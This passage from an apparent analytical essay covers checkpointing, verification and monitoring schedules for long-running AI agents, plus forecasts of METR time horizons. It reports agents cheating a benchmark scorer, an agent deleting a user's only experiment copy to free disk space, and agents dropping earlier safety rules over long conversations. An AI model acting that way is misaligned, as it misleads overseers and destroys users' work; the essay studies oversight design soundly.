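Supercomputer failures don't come at a constant rate either. In *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024) report that Weibull and lognormal distributions describe processor failures better than exponential ones. When the Weibull shape is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so the intervals between checkpoints should grow as a run goes on. Nobody knows exactly how much operators lose by keeping the intervals equal, but according to the survey, equal spacing seems good enough in many cases.

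Failures also cluster. A broken cooling system, for example, can bring down one machine after another. An earlier study of nine systems found such clusters in all of them and proposed a shorter checkpoint interval during clusters than in normal periods.

An operator can use the same idea when tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, hard tasks had a half-life of one hour and easy ones 16 hours. If those were hours of running time, the best spacing would be 16 minutes for hard tasks and 64 minutes for easy ones. The operator could start with short intervals, lengthen them as the agent passes checks, and shorten them again if it fails one, because a task on which the agent keeps passing is probably easy.

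If the hazard instead rises during every task, the intervals should shrink as the task goes on. If the rate climbs from one error per eight hours to one per two hours, the best spacing falls from 38 minutes to 19. But keeping it at 27 minutes throughout adds only about 6% to the overhead at either extreme. Whether k is above or below 1 is unsettled, but this matters much less for spacing checkpoints than for predicting whether an unchecked run will succeed.

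A fresh start at a checkpoint may also reset the hazard. Zhao tested this on the arithmetic chains by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, the same level as when the first 24 steps were a separate task. The restart shortened the lists the model had to read and also removed its earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Zhao also supplied the correct starting value, which in practice someone has to verify first.

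If a fresh start resets a rising hazard, verified checkpoints save more time than the formula predicts. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to the time since the last fresh start, and an uninterrupted eight-hour run still succeeds 13.5% of the time. With hourly checks, the job would take 8.7 hours, compared with 10.7 at a constant hazard. But if the hazard rises because the project keeps growing, the agent faces the same large project after a restart, so checkpoints don't save this extra time.

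### Checks that miss errors

In the eight-hour example, suppose the check catches 90% of bad intervals, and later checks never find what an earlier one missed. With 18 intervals, the finished job is right 81% of the time. If the check catches half of the bad intervals, that falls to 36%. More checks of the same kind won't help if they all miss the same errors, as may happen when an AI reviewer is the same model as the agent. Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work, as some did when they cheated the scorer in SWE-Marathon.

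False alarms do less damage. A check that also rejects 5% of good intervals makes the job about half an hour longer, provided the agent can redo the work.

When a check can miss an error that a later one catches, old checkpoints become useful again. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) calculates the risk that every stored checkpoint is already corrupt when an error is detected. The simulated machine kept three checkpoints, had an error about every nine hours and took about 18 minutes on average to detect one. When each save took ten minutes and checkpoints were spaced for the best speed, the risk over a ten-day job was about 1 in 2,600. When each save took one minute, the risk rose to 1 in 2, because the best spacing was shorter and the three checkpoints covered much less time. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping some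 older checkpoints as well as the latest ones.

Checks and saves can happen at different rates. If a check is much quicker than a save, it can be worth adding checks between saves to catch errors sooner. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that two extra checks per save are worthwhile if a check takes at most a third as long as a save. Agents often face the opposite situation, because copying files takes seconds while a full set of tests can take many minutes. It can then make sense to save several times per check and, if the check fails, to test the saved states until one passes. But the 2013 paper found this worthwhile only when saves were far quicker than checks. With six-second saves, 100-second checks and an error every 53 minutes, the best plan was one check for every three saves.

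Saving an agent's state can also be harder than copying its files. Several coding agents use Git to restore a project, but according to *DeltaBox* (2026), this leaves running programs in their later state, so they no longer match the restored files. DeltaBox saves both the files and the state of running programs in milliseconds. The memory involved can be large. Chang and colleagues measured a peak of 28 GB for one agent session. The agent's conversation must match the restored files too. *SPROUT* (2026), a system that trains software agents by resuming them from recorded states, restores only to points between turns, because partway through a turn the agent has already committed to its remaining tool calls and no saved conversation matches the half-finished state.

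### Actions a checkpoint can't undo

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo actions such as sending an email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the world, only some of which are reversible. Restoring a checkpoint can even make matters worse. If an agent pays an invoice, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint made before the payment, it may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

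One partial remedy is a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. Database engineers proposed this approach in 1987 for transactions too long to lock everything else out. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM, a 2025 system for agents, prepares compensating actions for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Preparation matters because some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database must first copy its contents. External mail and payments cannot be reversed, so CoAgent holds them back until the agents ahead in its ordering have committed their work.

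*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds back outside effects until software has checked the whole sequence of actions that led to them. It reports fewer failures with irreversible effects, but modestly more delays and requests for approval.

The spacing formulas don't apply to actions that can't be undone, because they assume that the only harm from an error is the time spent redoing the work. An operator should put a check immediately before any such action, even if the last check was recent. In the eight-hour example, an agent that reaches a payment 27 minutes after its last check has a 10.5% chance of having made an error since then.

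### Retries that repeat the mistake

If an agent fails because a step is too hard for it, retrying from the last checkpoint will probably fail too. If one of the 18 intervals in the example contained a problem the agent solves on only 5% of attempts, that interval would take about 9.6 hours on average, nearly as long as the whole job was supposed to take. An earlier decision that passed its check may also have caused the failure, so going back only one checkpoint may not be enough.

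Recent experiments suggest that repeated mistakes are common. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves an agent's conversation and files before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point to restore and writes a note about what went wrong, which it keeps after the restore. The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, where a program checked each submission against a hidden list of requirements and reported the first requirement it failed.

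| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |

Without the note, going back was worse than carrying on. If each retry's outcome were independent of earlier attempts, the note would have made no difference. The stopping rule probably exaggerates the effect, however, because it ended a run after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement, which penalizes an agent that repeats itself.

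An agent can fail a task by rolling back too far or not at all. In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files, then catalogue a set of files without altering six deliberately broken ones. An agent with no rollback repaired the library but then overwrote the broken files with valid ones and couldn't recreate the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost the repairs, and it failed 26 times. AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

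The gain of 26 percentage points is probably near the upper end of what to expect. An AI agent wrote the tasks under Zhuang and colleagues' rules, adapting problems from five existing benchmarks. The tasks often involve operations that are hard to reverse, and the checking program tested exactly the requirements that decided success. On the original tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the five benchmarks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, and restarting from the beginning with notes lowered it to 70.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also set no limit on steps or tokens, so part of the gain may come from longer runs. A fairer test of recovery started from 50 runs that had already got stuck. From the same saved state and with the same prompt, AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, while an agent that just continued rescued 8%.

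Gains are smaller when a model has to judge its own progress. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model review each run every few steps and decide whether to go back. Averaged over three benchmarks, their system beat the best alternative by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. On simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary agent succeeded 67.9% of the time. Rollback alone raised that to 69.4%, keeping lessons without rollback raised it to 70.5%, and doing both raised it to 76.8%.

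Their comparison with GA-Rollback, a 2025 system, suggests that false alarms can hurt performance after all when the number of steps is limited. GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task on the science experiments, while the new system did so about once. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback averaged 47.7% across the three benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for an agent with no recovery system. Each unnecessary rollback discards good work and uses up steps. The timing of reviews also mattered. On the science experiments, reviewing at fixed intervals gave 69.0%, compared with 76.8% when the reviewer scheduled its next check sooner for runs that seemed to be going badly.

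### A project in which a computer checked every part

At least one large agent project has had nearly ideal checks. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They used Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which is 13 million lines long.

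Without checks, a project of this size would almost certainly contain errors. If each of the 29,500 theorems independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof, and an agent tries again. Each accepted theorem is a checkpoint that stays valid whatever happens later, and no attempt has outside effects that would need to be undone.

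Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether an intermediate theorem is worth proving or means what its author intended. A badly chosen intermediate theorem could waste days, but it couldn't make the final result false, because Lean checks the whole proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

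The agents also needed a way to divide the work, so they used Prove2Me, which breaks a large theorem into small pieces and records which pieces depend on which. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work. Lean was available in those attempts too, so a perfect check was not enough by itself.

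The project shows that agents can sustain 11 days of work when a computer can verify every part. We can't use it to estimate a hazard rate, because it doesn't show how often the agents erred between checks and because companies are more likely to publish projects that succeed. The agents also had human proofs to guide them. A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem told The Next Web that the result reveals nothing new about mathematics itself (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

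Most long jobs lack such a checker. Software tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and no program can certify that a market analysis is sound or that a design will suit its users. For that work, the check may be a person reading the result, so V is measured in hours and some errors still get through. If each check in the eight-hour example took an hour instead of two minutes, the formula would place checks about two hours apart, and the job would take about 20 hours, including nearly seven hours of review.

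## Dividing a monitoring budget

When a check takes an hour of a person's time, an operator with many agents can't check every run closely. The operator has to decide which runs to look at, and how often, to find ordinary errors and unwanted actions early. This monitoring doesn't have to stop the agent or certify its work, unlike the checks that must pass before a save.

### How often to look

Reliability engineers face the same problem with standby equipment. A hospital's backup generator can fail without anyone noticing until someone tests it or the power goes out. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan modelled this with a cost c₁ for each check and a cost c₂ for each hour between a failure and its discovery.

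Their exact solution is awkward to compute, because each check time depends on the ones before it and the engineer has to find the first by trial and error. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) simplified the problem by assuming that checks are frequent enough to describe as a density, n(t) checks per hour. An error then goes unnoticed for half the gap between checks on average, or 1/(2n) hours. If the hazard is h(t), the expected cost per hour for a run that is still on course is

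c₁ · n(t) + c₂ · h(t) / (2n(t))

As with the spacing of checkpoints, the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

n(t) = √( c₂ · h(t) / (2c₁) )

The frequency of checks should therefore be proportional to the square root of the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the checks are evenly spaced. Adachi and Nishida (1983) note in *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance* that even spacing is optimal only in that case.

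The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* compares Keller's rule with the exact solution for a machine whose hazard rises in proportion to its age (k = 2). The rule schedules the first check about 14% too early and the tenth within half a percent of the best time. That is accurate enough for agents, because the uncertainty in their hazard is much larger than these errors.

### Ten checks in eight hours

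Suppose an operator can afford ten checks of an eight-hour run, the last of them at the end. With a fixed number of checks, the operator no longer needs to know c₁ and c₂, only how the hazard changes. For a Weibull hazard with shape k, check number j belongs at

8 h × (j/10)^(2/(k+1))

The last two columns of the table give the average time an error goes unnoticed, assuming errors are rare and every check finds any existing error.

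| k | First check | Half of the checks used by | Delay with this schedule | Delay with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27 min | 3.4 h | 24 min | 26 min |
| 1 | 48 min | 4 h | 24 min | 24 min |
| 1.4 | 70 min | 4.5 h | 23 min | 24 min |
| 2 | 1.7 h | 5.0 h | 20 min | 23 min |

The shape parameter k greatly changes the timing of the first check but only moderately changes the rest of the schedule. Zhao's median estimates of k for leading models were 1.9 and 2.6, but they could be too high if longer tasks are harder from the start. An operator who doesn't trust any estimate of k can space the checks evenly, which adds at most three minutes of delay.

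### A hazard that falls only on average

Choosing a schedule from pooled data is riskier than getting k slightly wrong. In the earlier example, with half-lives of one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones, the pooled hazard fell steeply even though the hazard on each task was constant. If those are hours of running time, applying the square-root rule to the pooled hazard puts the first of ten checks at 28 minutes and the last two 74 minutes apart. On a hard task, an agent that has made no error by the ninth check has a 57% chance of making one before the tenth.

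The pooled schedule is still reasonable for an operator who can't tell the tasks apart and abandons a run at its first error, because few runs on hard tasks last long. It stops being reasonable if reviewers correct the errors they find and let the agent continue. The pooled hazard was measured without these corrections, so it becomes less reliable as reviewers catch more errors. If runs on hard tasks no longer drop out, they still make up half of all runs after four hours, and the average chance of an error in the next hour is 27%, not the 7% that the pooled curve predicts.

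Knowing which tasks are hard helps more than knowing k. The hazard is 16 times as high on hard tasks as on easy ones, so hard tasks should get four times as many checks. An operator who monitors one run of each kind and corrects errors as they are found can cut the average delay from 24 minutes to 18 by switching from ten checks on each run to 16 on the hard one and four on the easy one. An operator who can't judge difficulty in advance can space checks using the run's record of passed and failed checks, as with checkpoints.

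### Staffing for a few long reviews

Heavy-tailed run times make it harder to decide how many reviewers to employ. In the lognormal example, the median run takes 10 minutes and the mean is 31. If reviewing a run takes a tenth as long as the run itself, a thousand runs need 51 hours of review on average, and the longest 100 account for 30 of those hours.

A small pilot will usually give a lower figure, because it is likely to miss the longest 1% of runs. Without them the average run lasts 25 minutes, so an operator who scaled up that average would plan for 41 hours instead of 51.

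Even with enough reviewers for the average load, long reviews hold up the short ones behind them. For a single reviewer who takes runs in order of arrival, and runs that arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and C is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. For exponential review times, C is 1, so the middle factor is 1. For the lognormal, C² = exp(σ²) − 1 = 8.5 and the middle factor is 4.7, so the wait is 4.7 times as long as in the exponential case.

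If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and a review takes 3.1 minutes on average, the average wait is 12 minutes in the exponential case and 58 minutes in the lognormal case. An agent that has gone wrong may keep working throughout that wait. To reduce the lognormal wait to 12 minutes without changing how reviews are assigned, the operator would need enough staff for each reviewer to be idle more than half the time.

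A remedy that takes fewer resources is to separate the long reviews. If the first reviewer spends at most 12 minutes on any run and hands the rest of the review to a colleague, about 5% of runs need the colleague, who is busy a fifth of the time. The wait for the first reviewer falls to five minutes. The first reviewer's lighter workload explains only part of the shorter wait, because with that same lighter workload but no 12-minute cap, the wait would still be 22 minutes.

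Chang and colleagues found the same kind of blockage in the computers that serve agents. Run times differed by up to 32 times among tasks that shared one component, so short tasks got stuck behind long ones in a single queue. Serving different kinds of task separately reduced delays by 29–40%.

### Which runs to look at

An operator who can't review everything can sample whole runs, sample stretches of running time, or review a run only once it becomes unusually long. The table compares these methods for 1,000 runs from the lognormal example, which together last 513 hours.

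| Method | Running time reviewed | Chance of seeing part of a 10-minute run | Chance of seeing part of a 5.5-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every run | 513 h | 100% | 100% |
| Review a random 10% of runs in full | 51 h | 10% | 10% |
| Review a random 10% of ten-minute segments | 51 h | 10% | 97% |
| Review ten minutes of each run that reaches two hours | 8 h | 0% | 100% |

Sampling by run is the simplest way to estimate what share of runs go wrong, because every run has the same chance of selection. But it misses 90% of the very long runs, and the workload varies widely with how many of them are sampled.

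Sampling by minute puts monitoring effort where agents spend their time, but it overrepresents long runs. A randomly chosen minute falls in a run that lasts 4.9 hours on average, while the average run lasts 31 minutes. To estimate the share of *runs* that go wrong, an analyst has to weight each sampled run by the inverse of its length.

Escalating by length takes the least reviewer time and can save the most run time per review. Only 5% of runs reach two hours, but those that do continue for another 2.6 hours on average, so stopping a bad one saves far more time than stopping a typical run. But nobody reviews short runs that finish with a wrong answer. Early errors also go unseen until the run reaches the threshold, and in the coding logs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. An operator with 51 hours for review could spend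 ten minutes on every long run and still have 43 hours for a random sample of the others.

The agent's own warnings are a poor substitute for a length threshold. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether models notice that they will run out of budget before they solve a task. In runs that failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

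*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who had intervened because an agent was taking too much time or money, 63% wanted agents to check in when they used more than expected, compared with 20% of the other respondents. But only 20% of all respondents kept logs of agents' actions or audited them, and without logs an operator can't sample past runs by minute or find out when errors happened.

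### What checks cost and what they catch

Checks during a run can save people time even on short tasks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, they typically read the log from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers built a model that accounts for the time these steps take when scheduling confirmation requests. They then had 48 people supervise agents both with the model's schedule and with a single check at the end. The schedule cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

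Automated checks save human time but use more computation. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In the checked versions, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed action, and it could reject an action up to three times. Checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Token use also had a long tail. One checked version of GLM-4-9B averaged 130,000 tokens per airline run, but used 355,000 at the 95th percentile.

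The benefit was small. The share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule stayed below 5% in most settings. The clearest improvement was for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, from about 1 run in 150 to 7 or 8 in 150.

The reviewer must have missed most of the violations that the final audit counted, because the software let a repeatedly rejected action through in fewer than 1.5% of checked runs. This makes Sah and colleagues' report that the reviewer intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules unconvincing. The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where nearly all of the completed tasks still involved a violation. The agents also usually failed whether or not the reviewer intervened, so failure to recover after a rejection, which Sah and colleagues blame for the poor results, is not a convincing explanation. Runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the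 time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

The study therefore gives a useful estimate of the cost of checking every action, but only weak evidence about what better models would gain. It also doesn't show how the cost grows with task length, because "horizon" in the paper's full title refers to the limit on conversation turns.

More specialised reviewers can do better. When Rahman and colleagues used Scout, their small error-finding model, to choose the best of several runs at the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on coding tasks. These gains also require paying for the extra runs.

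### People get worse at approving actions

The inspection formula assumes that every check finds any existing error. But in a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who approved an agent's actions one at a time usually missed a dangerous one. The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

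An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. People caught only six commands that it missed, so using both in sequence would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about, so the gap may be smaller in real work. The decline over a session is still a reason not to keep adding approval requests to a long run, since each request may make people less careful with the next.

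Fewer, more substantial checks may hold people's attention better. Claude Code users approve 97% of action requests but reject 39% of plans. Attention can't explain all of that difference, because most individual commands are harmless and a plan gives users more to disagree with.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between reviewing code and approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or accessing the internet, without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

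Human oversight also decreases as tasks get more complex. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

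Watching an agent continuously is practical when its runs are short. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, the runs that stood out as long lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Nobody knows how well people would watch an eight-hour run, but the results for approval requests suggest that operators should schedule specific checks instead of relying on continuous attention.

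### Harmful actions need their own hazard

A monitoring schedule based on task failures may be poorly suited to catching harmful actions, because an agent can do damage while completing a task successfully. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark recorded a success.

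The two risks can also change differently as a run gets longer. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep following safety rules from much earlier in a conversation. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before it deletes anything. After a long stretch of unrelated work, the user asks it to carry on tidying but doesn't repeat the rule.

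| GPT-5.5, rule not repeated | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Total completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 90.3% | 1.0% | 91.3% |
| Long history | 76.3% | 12.4% | 88.7% |

An evaluator who recorded only task completion would see the completion rate drop by less than three percentage points and miss a twelvefold rise in violations. When the user repeated the rule after the long history, unsafe completions fell to 1.0%. For this kind of harm, a reminder before each risky task may be a better use of the budget than another reviewer.

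The researchers also prove that a declining chance of violation isn't necessarily safe in the long run. Suppose the chance is 1 in 101 at the first opportunity, 1 in 102 at the second, and so on. The agent has a 50% chance of at least one violation within 100 opportunities, and a violation is certain if the opportunities never stop. A violation is eventually certain unless the chances shrink fast enough that their sum over all opportunities is finite.

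Counting violations per run can make longer tasks look riskier because they contain more opportunities for harm. *SafeManip* (2026) tested AI-controlled robots on household tasks. The share of runs with at least one safety violation rose from 12% on tasks with a single action to 60% on long tasks, partly because longer runs involved more contacts, placements and food handling. In a second set of tasks, none of them long, the share stayed below 11%. To find out whether each action is becoming more dangerous, an evaluator has to divide violations by opportunities, such as deletions, payments or objects handled.

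The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the number of steps until an agent's first violation, which gives the data for a hazard curve separate from the one for task failure. An analysis of task failure follows each run only until its fatal error. An analysis of harmful actions should follow each run until its first violation or its end, because an agent that has already ruined its task can still delete files or send emails while trying to repair its mistake.

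Measuring rare harms also takes many runs. If 300 independent runs contain no violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1% per run. An operator who handles 10,000 runs a month could still see up to about 100 violations.

The square-root rule doesn't work for harm that happens all at once, because finding it sooner doesn't undo it. Someone or something has to check actions that could cause such harm before the agent takes them. These actions may be rare enough for this to be practical. In its study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. Claude made those classifications from limited context, so the true share could be higher. A reviewer who sees only the irreversible actions has far fewer requests to approve and more reason to read each one.

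## Projecting longer tasks and higher reliability

A forecast that agents will do "a month of work by 2028" could mean that the 50% horizon will reach a month by then, that agents will sometimes finish month-long tasks, or that they will finish tasks of a useful length so reliably, say 99% of the time, that hardly anyone needs to check the results. Projecting the 50% horizon requires only a growth rate. Projecting the other two also requires knowing the shape of the success curve far from the 50% point, where there is little data. Month-long tasks are far longer than any in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

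### How fast the 50% horizon has grown

METR's first study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published new estimates using the larger task suite. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reported them.

| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
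| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

Growth looks faster in more recent periods, but those estimates are based on fewer models. Growth estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend since 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

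The choice of period can double a one-year forecast. A five-hour horizon in November 2025 grows to 20 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubles every 196 days, and to 40 hours if it doubles every 131 days. In January 2026, Cotra started from the slower trend, allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which would match the faster trend, although that figure comes from METR's newer suite.

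Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but that figure fits the models released since 2023.

Growth may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison uses a general capability index, not time horizons. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the finding.

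### Why the curve hardly affects this trend

Most models' 50% horizons lie well inside the range of METR's task lengths, so any curve that fits the results has to cross 50% at about the same task length. Even for Opus 4.6, choosing a different one of Barry's curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.5, which moves a forecast date by just over two months if horizons double every four months. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

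Readers of *How to game the METR plot* tested this in the comments. A METR employee replaced the log-logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of human time and still got exponential growth. Another reader estimated success at each length from nearby tasks alone, without assuming a formula for the whole curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post had already recovered the trend from each model's overall score, without using data on which tasks the model solved.

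The METR employee explained that the suite's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, while models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each gain of a few points therefore multiplies the horizon. One commenter calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon, though their overall scores were 75% and 70%. So the trend depends a lot on how task length relates to difficulty and very little on the curve.

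Nguyen and Fithian found further evidence of this. Their model gives each AI an ability score that has no units of time. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's chart may show a steady rise in ability that the analyst converts into hours. Nobody knows the conversion beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 100 and 1,000 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could lengthen the horizon tenfold. If difficulty rose unusually steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while ability kept improving.

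### Four kinds of growth that fit equally well

Even with a reliable conversion into hours, the trend might not stay exponential. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four patterns of growth in ability to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, and all four fitted about equally well. A straight line gives exponential growth in horizons, and a quadratic gives accelerating growth. A power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. The table shows when Moss's 50% horizon reaches two lengths, with 95% credible intervals.

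| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Moss included 125 years because some forecasters use it as the horizon at which AI could automate coding. The linear and quadratic curves reach the shorter length 10 months apart and the longer one 31 months apart.

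These dates make sense only if a month includes every hour, roughly 730 in total, whereas METR counts a month as 167 working hours. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, this difference moves the date by about nine months, nearly as much as the choice between linear and quadratic growth does.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's first paper, replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it well. Moss added the older models and found that the four curves still fit almost equally well, though the early models put a kink in the trend that a single smooth curve did not fit well. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats human times as exact.

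Theory doesn't settle whether growth in time horizons will speed up or slow down. METR's note on limitations gives an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But in one well-known forecasting model, changing only the parameter for how strongly growth accelerates moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, instead predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer scale it up as quickly. The horizons reported in 2026 show no clear slowdown yet.

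### One growth rate, several dates

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours today, the horizon doubles every four months, and the shape of the success curve never changes. The table shows how many months pass before the agent reaches four milestones.

| Milestone | Exponential | Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on 2,000-hour tasks | 28 | 28 | 28 |
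| 10% success on 2,000-hour tasks | 21 | 13 | 16 |
| 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 99% success on 8-hour tasks | 20 | 26 | 37 |

The curves all give the same date for the agent completing half of the tasks that take a person a working year, because the 50% horizon is all they have in common. Their other forecasts differ, and no curve is optimistic on every question. The exponential gives the earliest date for 99% reliability on a day's work and the latest date for occasional success on a year's work. A forecaster who chooses a cautious curve for one of these questions may therefore be choosing an optimistic one for the other.

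Forecasting when agents will complete one-day jobs with 99% reliability requires assuming that the trend in 50% horizons continues far beyond any task METR has timed. When the agent's 99% horizon reaches eight hours, its 50% horizon would be about 550 hours under the exponential model, 1,600 under the log-logistic and 9,300 under the Weibull, which is more than four and a half years of full-time work.

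In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord made the same kind of calculation for a constant hazard and METR's original seven-month doubling time. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten, so it takes log₂10, or 3.3, doublings to make up. On the log-logistic and Weibull curves, it takes about 3.3/β and 3.3/κ doublings respectively. At four months per doubling, an extra nine takes 13 months on the exponential, 15 on the log-logistic and 22 on the Weibull. These waits grow in proportion to the doubling time, so at seven months per doubling, the 99% milestone arrives after 36, 46 or 64 months, depending on the curve.

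### Does the shape stay fixed?

METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar. The two doubling times are still only three days apart in the revised version of its first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). But this supports a fixed shape only between 50% and 80%, for models up to early 2025.

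Fitting each model separately suggests that later models have shallower slopes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's corrected horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope β of 1.37. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6, released a year later, imply 0.60. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, readers noticed that the 80% trend had slowed after OpenAI's o3 while the 50% trend had not.

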